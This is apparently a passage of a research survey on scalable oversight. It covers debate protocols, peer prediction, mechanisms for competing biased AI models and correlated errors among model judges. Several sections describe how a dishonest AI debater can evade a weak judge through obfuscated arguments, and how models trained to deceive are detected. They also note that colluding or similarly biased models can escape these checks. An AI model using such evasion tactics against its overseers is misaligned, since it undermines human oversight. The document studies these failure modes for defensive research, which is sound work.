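A judge with little time also needs a rule for what each side must show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a listener who can hear only two arguments about five equally important aspects of a question. Each aspect favours one of two outcomes, and the correct outcome is the one most aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, can't lie, and can cite only aspects that favour their own side. The table shows how many of the 32 possible cases lead to a wrong verdict, with a coin toss counting as half a mistake.

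| Procedure | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater, who wins by citing any two favourable aspects | 10 |
| One debater, under the best rule | 4 |
| Two debaters speaking at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater followed by a reply from the other, under the best rule | 3 |

The best rule for one debater divides the aspects into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both arguments to come from the same group. This removes six of the ten mistakes. Adding a rival who replies removes one more mistake, while adding a rival who speaks at the same time makes the result slightly worse.

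Under the best rule for a debate with a reply, some replies count and others don't, even when they are equally strong. For example, if the first debater cites aspect 1, the second wins only by citing aspect 2. The listener can take any other reply as an admission that aspect 2 favours the first debater. But people may find such a rule hard to state or follow. If the rule can refer only to a natural grouping of the aspects, such as cities inside and outside the Far East, the best debate with a reply leads to seven mistakes. The best rule for a single debater can be stated using that grouping and leads to only four.

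Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a procedure in which the listener makes no mistakes. One debater names three aspects that supposedly favour their side, and the other wins by proving that one of them doesn't, so the listener checks at most one aspect. Like the debate over Alice's email change, this procedure pairs a broad claim with a narrow refutation. It avoids all mistakes here because the opponent knows every aspect and the listener can check any of them.

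Another round can also do harm. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, study two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to disclose to a court. They then let one party question the other to persuade the court that the other withheld relevant evidence. Without appropriate safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse.

### When the judge cannot verify the advice

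Economists call costless, unverifiable messages cheap talk. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) consider two experts who know the truth and send such messages to a decision-maker. They find that no equilibrium exists in which the experts reveal everything. Consulting both experts is never better than consulting one when both are biased in the same direction, but it helps when their biases are opposed.

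In their model, the decision concerns a single quantity. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, finds that decisions with more than one dimension typically do allow full revelation, even if the experts' interests differ greatly from the decision-maker's. Suppose a company has to choose the size of a repair and its release date. One expert wants too large a repair but is neutral about the date, while the other wants too early a date but is neutral about the size. The company can ask the first expert about the date and the second about the size.

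The method also works when biases mix both parts, because the company can divide the decision along other lines. Battaglini (1999), an earlier version, shows that with two dimensions and quadratic losses, it is enough that the experts' preferred outcomes and the decision-maker's don't all lie on one line. Two experts with exactly opposite biases fail this condition. So when the judge can't verify claims, experts who are biased about different things are more useful than experts who want opposite outcomes. A debate over a single approve-or-reject verdict has no second dimension to use this way.

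Battaglini's result requires that both experts observe the situation and that the company know the experts' preferences. The two-dimensional equilibrium survives very rare mistakes by the experts, even large ones, but the fully revealing equilibria that sometimes exist in one dimension do not.

### Competition among models with different aims

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask how well a user can do with several AI models when none of them shares the user's aims. Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the models' utility functions, with no negative weights, is close to the user's utility plus a constant. In geometric terms, the user's utility lies near the convex hull of the models' utilities.

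Their example is a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 0.7 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.5, and each company's model adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug. The model from the maker of B rates B at 0.8 and A at 0.7, so it ranks the worse drug higher. But the average of the two models' ratings is 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B. The companies' biases cancel out in the comparison because they raise both averages by 0.15.

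Collina and colleagues assume that each provider commits to a fixed way of conversing, as it does when it deploys a model with fixed weights. In one version, the user evaluates all the models and then chooses one. In equilibrium, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model. If the user did much worse, a switch to aligned advice would raise the weighted sum of the providers' utilities, so at least one provider would gain from the switch. That provider could win the user by offering the aligned advice.

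In another version, the user talks to every model and responds optimally. If a perfectly aligned model could have led the user to the best action given everyone's information, the user takes that action in every equilibrium. A third result covers a user who reports their expectations truthfully and usually, but not always, picks the better option. This user also does nearly as well as with an aligned model, as long as such a model could have taught them the approximate value of each action.

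These results require the user to know how each model behaves, or to evaluate the models well enough to choose the best one, but not to verify individual claims. They also depend heavily on the convex-hull condition. Suppose physiotherapy is worth 0.72 to the same patient, and neither company profits from it. No weighting of the two models then ranks physiotherapy first, because both are biased towards drugs.

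To test the condition, Collina and colleagues asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt and under 100 rephrasings of it. A weighted combination of the rephrased versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys. The survey test is more informative, because rephrasings of one prompt vary around the intended target almost by design. But a fitted combination can always put all its weight on the best single model, so some improvement is expected. The guarantee depends on how close the best combination comes to the user's utility, and a sizeable gap could remain.

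### Scoring models by their peers' answers

When no judge can assess an answer directly, a designer can reward a model according to what other models answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction, a method developed to reward honest answers in crowdsourcing. An expert model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives the change in the natural logarithm of that probability as a reward. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the participant gains about 0.92, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the participant loses about 0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, and nobody has to know the right answer.

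Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, which requires many participants and experts drawn from the same population, and limits on how much their beliefs vary. For a four-option question, with a combined limit of 2 on that variation, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

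The experiments used far smaller groups. Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the model, one of which they had told to deceive, and had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score them. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subject areas, and the training used none of the correct answers.

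In a separate evaluation, ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it identified deception better as the size gap widened. Scoring the full set of questions with two participants took 20 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a standard evaluation of one model.

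These results show that a weak expert can identify some models that have been instructed to give deceptive answers. They don't show that it can handle models that coordinate, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Even when every model is honest, a wrong answer can score well. The theorems count an answer as honest if it reports what the model believes, so if all the models have learned the same misconception, repeating it predicts their peers' answers well and earns a high score.

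Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control agents' actions as well as their reports. Their Proposition 7 applies to two or more agents, each with a finite number of possible types. A type is a combination of aims, abilities and beliefs. Each agent reports its type and earns a score for how well that type's beliefs predict the other agents' reports. Another payment cancels the agent's own interest in the chosen action, and any action outside the plan receives an infinitely bad reward. If the score is large enough, reporting honestly and following the plan is an equilibrium for any plan the agents are able to carry out.

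This works only if different types have different beliefs about the other agents and the designer knows those beliefs. Suppose one type expects a peer to give a certain report with probability 0.7, another type expects it with probability 0.6, and lying gains an agent at most 1. The designer then has to multiply the score by at least 50. If the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.69, the minimum rises to 5,000. If two types have the same beliefs, the score can't separate them however large it is, so a harmful model can pass for a harmless one if both expect the same of their peers. The cancelling payment is also hard to calculate when an agent's interest depends on the true state of the world, because the payment then depends on that state too and the designer must know it.

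### Rewards that depend on a rival's action

The mechanism in Proposition 8 of the same paper doesn't require reports or require the human to know the true state, θ. Two agents observe θ, and each chooses an action. The human wants both actions to equal θ, but the agents want θ + *b*₁ and θ + *b*₂. Each agent's reward depends on the difference between the two actions.

The result assumes that each agent's bias determines the other's through a known curve, *b*₂ = *f*(*b*₁). The curve must be continuous, pass through zero and always slope downwards, so that if one agent wants too much, the other wants too little. The designer knows the curve but neither bias. The designer chooses a positive number, η, that sets how much the actions will differ. The rewards produce a single equilibrium, in which the human's loss is η²(*b*₂ − *b*₁)²/2. The designer can make this loss as small as it likes by choosing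 a small enough η.

The simplest case is *f*(*x*) = −*x*, where the biases are equal and opposite. With η = 0.1, the reward formulas reduce to a penalty on each agent of 4.5 times the squared difference between the agents' actions. Suppose the biases are 0.2 and −0.2. Without the penalty, the agents choose θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2, and the human's loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With the penalty, each agent gives up most of its bias to reduce the disagreement, so they choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02, and the loss falls to 0.0008.

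The penalty draws the agents towards the midpoint between their preferred actions, which in this case is θ. If the second agent's bias were always half as large as the first's and in the opposite direction, an equal penalty would draw them towards a point other than θ. The formulas correct for this by penalising the more biased agent a little over twice as heavily. The designer therefore needs to know how the biases are related, but not how large they are.

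Now suppose both agents have a bias of 0.2, which the assumed curve rules out. Under the same rewards, both choose θ + 0.2. They agree, so there is no penalty, and the loss stays at 0.08. Any two biases can be written as *c* + *d* and *c* − *d*, where *c* is the part they share. The first-order conditions give a loss of 2*c*² + 2η²*d*², compared with 2*c*² + 2*d*² without the rewards. Competition almost eliminates the opposed part of the bias but leaves the shared part unchanged.

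It can even make an unbiased agent worse. If one agent has a bias of 0.3 and the other has none, the total loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.045. But the unbiased agent, which would have chosen θ on its own, now chooses θ + 0.135 to avoid disagreeing with its partner. Bergemann and colleagues don't settle how best to design such rewards when the biases don't follow a known curve.

Two models trained on similar data, or rewarded by the same flawed evaluator, could easily share a bias. Increasing the penalty for disagreement wouldn't help, since they already agree. The human would have to correct both models some other way, such as by placing a fixed cap on their actions, and would need to know the direction of the bias to set the cap.

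## What debate lets a limited judge verify, and under which assumptions

The economic models explain when rival interests produce better evidence. We can use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need, to study how hard a question two rival AIs can help a much weaker judge settle. The argument that debate lets the judge settle harder questions has four premises, and there is a separate objection to each.

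1. Whenever a claim is false, a series of narrower questions leads to a false part that is small enough for the judge to assess. Irving and colleagues doubt that this is always so. A debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgments have to weigh several. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, which works perfectly when the considerations simply add up but may not work otherwise. Other arguments rely on concepts that the judge doesn't understand.
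2. The honest debater can afford to find the false part. The main objection is that a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, a long flawed argument whose flaw neither side can locate at reasonable cost.
3. The judge answers leaf questions correctly. Human judges make mistakes, and most of the proofs leave those mistakes out.
4. Both debaters play well. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two models may differ in ability, may lack the right incentives, and may both be untruthful. The models also have to learn what convinces the judge, which the proofs usually take as known.

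If all four premises hold, the honest debater wins and the judge reaches the right verdict. Since 2018, most of the theoretical work has been about how hard it is to find the false part.

### Halving a disputed computation

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE if the two debaters are optimal. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program with only 50 bits of memory can run for about a million billion steps before it repeats itself, so the judge can't follow every step.

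*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches a proof in which the debaters keep halving the disputed part of a computation. Suppose a program starts from 7. At each step it halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Alice claims that the program reaches 20 after eight steps, but it reaches 40.

Alice has to state the value at the halfway point, and says it is 17. That is true, so her error must be in the last four steps, and Bob disputes those. She now has to state the value after step six. She says 13, which does lead to 20 in two more steps, so Bob disputes the two steps from 17 to 13. Alice says the value after step five is 52. This is also true, so she is now claiming that a single step turns 52 into 13. The judge halves 52, gets 26 and rules for Bob.

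Halving works wherever Alice puts her lie, because if her claim about a stretch of the computation is false, her claim about at least one half of that stretch is false too. Eight steps take three rounds of halving and a trillion steps take 40, but the judge checks only one step in either case.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, and for a long computation that could mean running the whole program himself. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

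The 2026 paper also defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that the judge must read to be sure of the right answer. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob then gives the address of a gate she got wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 20 bits for the address and 3 for the values.

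This is close to the minimum number of bits the judge must read. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits to settle it by debate, and letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about 3 of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each question length.

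One bit is much less than one human judgment, and in the million-gate example 20 of the 23 bits only identify where the judge should look. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be enormously long. The paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so few bits when the debaters' computing power is limited or when the judge has to consult human values.

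### Treating human judgment as a black box

A judge can sometimes verify an answer without a second debater. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that one untrusted prover, a powerful system that tries to convince a weak verifier, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem and has only a small probability of convincing it of a wrong one. But his method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for how a lawyer decides that a contract clause is fair.

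Complexity theorists therefore model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The 2018 result on debate relativises, but Shamir's doesn't. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

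Suppose an answer depends on 10,000 human judgments, any one of which could reverse it, and the AI giving the answer misreports one of them. A judge who checks 100 at random will find the false one only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, for this kind of reason, no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle. A rival AI that can predict what people would say can point to the misreported judgment, so the judge has to check only that one.

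### Estimate, challenge, check one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either. The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the computation, including her predictions of what people would say. The other, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks it by asking a person at most one question.

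People disagree with one another and with themselves, so the main protocol treats each person's answer as random. The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to leave out studies with clear flaws, and deciding which studies those are takes judgment.

1. For each such question, Alice estimates the probability that a person would say yes. For one study, she estimates a probability of 3/4 that a rater would find a clear flaw.
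2. Alice and Bob together draw a random number that neither of them controls. It turns the estimate into a yes or a no, and the review continues from there.
3. Bob can stop at any step and challenge Alice's estimate.
4. The judge puts the challenged question to human raters many times. If the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does. If Bob never makes a challenge, the result of the review stands.

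The honest side wins at least three times in five, so the designer can repeat the debate and take the majority result.

Alice might still cheat by making thousands of tiny errors, each too small for the raters to detect. To rule this out, the theorem requires the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability that the final answer is yes changes by less than *K* times δ.

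Suppose a plan depends on 101 yes-or-no questions. If every answer must be yes, *K* can be as high as 101, because small doubts about the answers add up. If the plan depends only on the majority answer, *K* is never more than about 8. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with the square of *K*, so the plan that needs every yes can require about 160 times as many. In general, the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a million steps, that means well below 1,000.

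The number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can be very large. With the constants given in the paper, even a *K* of 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the challenged question. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, and the computer-checked version of this one uses different values. Still, the theorem is much more useful for understanding how the required resources grow than for estimating what a real debate would need.

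The more serious limitation is that Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge. For a large code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, argues that this should always be possible in principle. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, and on a standard assumption in computer science each can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can make the argument too long to be practical. If a model relies on a shortcut it learned from its whole training set, the version that people can check might be as long as the training set.

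### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Recursion seems like a natural way to avoid writing out a long explanation in full. Suppose an AI has a 1,000-step argument, and each step would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. If Alice writes only the short argument and then expands the one step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps.

But Bob may not know which step to dispute. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. In their example, a number is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into 1,000 intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that she is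 lying, but neither knows which interval contains a factor. At most two of her 1,000 claims are false, so if Bob disputes one at random, he has at most a 0.2% chance of choosing a false one.

The honest debater loses despite being right and as capable as its opponent. This problem also occurs outside cryptography, since obfuscated arguments appeared in Barnes's earlier experiments with debate.

The companion post explores a possible repair, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. He chooses two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about their product. If she again claims there are no factors, he can prove her wrong. But Bob can't always construct a puzzle whose answer he already knows. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, doing so is as hard as solving the original puzzle. Alice might also recognise the test and admit that she doesn't know.

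### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a more successful answer, which lets Bob admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses the subclaim on which the debate continues and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate ends with a leaf question, which the judge answers. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gains only if she got the direction right.

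Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each one a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one and will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

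Bob only needs to give estimates that Alice can't improve on, even if he doesn't know the truth. The proof constructs these estimates by having Bob play against Alice repeatedly and adjust them whenever she finds an error. The computation this takes grows with *q* times 4 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 192 for three subclaims and about 10 million for ten.

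Bob can now defeat an honest Alice's sound argument by expressing slight doubt about every part of it. The protocol therefore works for her only if the argument is stable. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ times ε. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2.

When ε is 0.1, the conclusion's probability may therefore move by at most 0.05. Suppose a conclusion requires two subclaims, both certainly true. If Bob's probability for each drops to 0.9, the probability of the conclusion drops to 0.81, so the argument isn't stable. If any two of three such subclaims are enough, the same drop leaves the conclusion at 0.972, so the argument is stable. The halving method behind the PSPACE result isn't stable, because it always requires both halves to be right.

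When an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness, not safety. They also suggest making arguments stable by voting across many pieces of evidence for each claim. Voting works only if the pieces are independent, which the protocol can't check, and wrongly assuming independence does threaten safety.

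The guarantee also requires the honest Alice to know the answer to every subclaim in her argument. It holds on average over a set of questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular one. With ε at 0.1, it guarantees correct answers to more than 60% of the questions. Raising that to 96% requires lowering ε to 0.01, and the number of subclaims in the theorem grows as ε shrinks. Even with ε at 0.1, there are on the order of 80 subclaims per level, and the factor in Bob's compute is then about 10⁵⁰. The theorem treats this factor as a constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the question.

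### A simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable problems without asking Bob for estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next level. At the bottom level, the judge answers one question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

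In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the published studies on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without reading any of the studies first, and have about a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about.

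If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the protocol, Alice can't rely on an argument that one error could overturn.

Li and colleagues measure how delicate an argument is by its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity theory. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. The paper also calls it ρ, although it isn't the ρ in the stability condition. In the example with 66 supporting studies, each study gets a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion needs every one of *q* subclaims, each gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is *q*. Bob picks subclaims with probability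 proportional to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

Under this rule, Alice loses when she falsely claims that the number is prime, even if nobody finds a factor. Her argument needs all 1,000 intervals to be free of factors, so its sensitivity is 1,000. An honest Alice would also lose if she defended a real prime this way, so she would have to find a less sensitive argument.

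If the sensitivity is at most 4 at each of three levels, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64, and 293 runs expose it at least once with a probability of at least 99%. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 leaf questions. The calculation assumes that the judge never gets a leaf question wrong, because an honest Alice has to win every run.

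With the 2023 protocol, the judge could have to answer only one question, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree. Sensitive debate takes more of the judge's time but much less of the debaters'. The table compares sensitive debate with prover-estimator debate.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitive debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate a probability for every subclaim | Measure the argument's sensitivity and pick a subclaim at random |
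| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob |
| Rewards | Paid every round, with stakes that rise each time | One win or loss at the end |
| Where honesty pays | On average over many questions | On each question |
| What the honest Bob needs to know about Alice's strategy | Enough to adapt to it | Nothing |

The last row compares two kinds of equilibrium. The 2025 result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. In sensitive debate, following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both sides, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. Removing the estimates, the rising stakes and Bob's need to adapt strengthens the guarantee, making this the clearest case in debate theory where a protocol with less structure does better.

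Bob's new task is also much easier, because he has to understand how Alice's subclaims support her conclusion but doesn't have to judge the subclaims themselves. When the rule for combining them is as simple as a majority vote, a short program could do his job, so it would matter much less whether the two debaters are equally able.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better on the same problems. Suppose every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, the tree has three levels, and all the leaf questions are different. Any procedure that is right 99% of the time then needs at least 63 answers from the black box, even if it has access to the whole tree and help from an honest Bob. This count includes the questions Bob would have to answer for himself. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal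 because the bound applies to each individual problem, not just the hardest ones.

To get past this limit, a protocol would have to use either something about human judgment beyond its answers or Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as Shamir's method requires, but they don't rule out some weaker assumption.

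### Checking a single AI

If sturdy arguments make Bob's job simple, the judge might not need him. Chen and colleagues show that the judge can manage without Bob in two cases, although it provably can't do so for every computation.

The first is a robust computation, whose final answer stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments in it, say 5%, are wrong. The AI lists every question it would put to a person and the answer it expects. It then commits to the list with a cryptographic hash, so that it can't change an entry without being caught. Next it proves, with standard cryptographic tools, that the computation gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right. The judge picks 90 entries at random and asks people those questions. If more than 5% of the list is wrong, the judge will find an error at least 99% of the time. If 5% or less is wrong, the final answer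 is still correct.

Chen and colleagues argue that computations that rely on human judgment should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. A designer can add robustness by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The cryptographic version takes little work but protects only against an AI that can't break the cryptography. The paper also gives a version that holds against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it needs more rounds and more work from the judge.

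The other case is an oracle that behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the judge can expose a false list of answers by checking a single random point. A designer can convert a database into this form, but nothing suggests that human judgment has this form.

Robustness is closely related to the condition in sensitive debate. Li and colleagues point out that a computation that survives errors in a share ε of its answers has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, or 20 in the 5% example. But neither protocol replaces the other, because the single-AI method needs the whole computation fixed at the start, while Alice can invent her subclaims as the debate goes on. A second debater is therefore most useful when nobody can write the procedure down in advance, or when one wrong judgment could reverse the result and the rival can find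 that error.

### When the AI's advantage is what it has learned

All these results treat the AI's advantage over the judge as computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the advantage is more likely to be knowledge. They start from the same assumption as the companion post, that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate any physical machine (they also allow for quantum computers). If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. An AI that seems to solve hard problems, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces.

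Debate's guarantees assume that both debaters play well, but a proof that the honest side has a winning strategy doesn't show that training will find it. Lechner and colleagues therefore model debate as a learning problem. In each round, a proposer answers a new question, a responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict on their arguments. At the start, the debaters know only a range of standards the judge might use, and they never see the true answers. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives over time.

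In some cases, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that help them learn the judge's standard from the verdict. An opposed responder argues only to win, so the proposer may learn nothing from its arguments. The paper also finds that the usual reward for winning debates works less well when the debaters have to learn, and proposes a reward based on regret, which measures how much worse a learner does than it could have done with hindsight.

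These are specially constructed cases, and they don't show that opposition usually slows learning. The model also leaves out an obvious danger of cooperation. Lechner and colleagues assume that both debaters want to give correct answers, but debate originally set two AIs against each other because their designers couldn't count on this.

Learning from debates is also unusually sensitive to wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each guess, a good method's error rate eventually falls to roughly the share of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems that a learner could master after *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but where *k* wrong verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to *d* times *k*. If *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, the debaters' error rate could stay on the order of 10% however long training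 lasts.

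## How evaluator errors shrink or grow across stages

Most of the debate proofs assume that the judge answers every leaf question correctly. When the judge sometimes errs, the damage depends on how the protocol combines the judge's answers. Adding a stage can almost eliminate one kind of error while multiplying another.

### Voting among judges

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Nine such judges would raise this to about 90%. If the judges all made exactly the same errors, the vote would still be right only 70% of the time.

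Most panels are somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of cases contain a trap, and each judge gets 90% of the ordinary cases right but only 10% of the traps. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. Taking the majority vote of three judges raises accuracy on ordinary cases to 97.2% but lowers it on traps to 2.8%, for a total of 73.6%. Adding more judges moves the total towards 75% but never past it, because a large panel gets almost every trap wrong.

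The effective number of votes measures this loss. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Ten judges are worth ten votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if the correlation is 1. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the panel. In the example with traps, ρ is about 0.57, so no panel of these judges is worth more than about 1.75 independent votes.

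### How similar model judges' errors are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

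Kohli counted any disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error and deliberately included items that divided the annotators, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers where the better one is known. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six votes on the original task.

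The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other three. The panel can still be useful, because a designer needs the right answers to find out which judge is best. On the dataset where the majority scored 72.0%, the average judge scored about 67.5%. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product data for online shops, finds that 21 judge configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel did better than every member. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. This makes it less likely that rephrasing each question to the same judge would make a computation robust.

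More accurate judges share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. The three models come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, almost the same as in the example with traps, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The errors of five much weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same comparisons. Differences in difficulty between comparisons don't seem to explain this, because the correlation among the three frontier models barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard the weaker models found each comparison.

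Weaker judges can add independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with the five open models, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three most accurate judges alone reached 93.3%, with only 1.4 effective votes. The effective number of votes indicates how much to trust agreement within a panel, but it is a poor guide to which panel is most accurate. It can even rise while the verdicts get worse, if a new error affects only some of the judges. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. On all eight factuality datasets they tested, this method selected a plain majority vote.

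Earlier studies found the same pattern in many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company.

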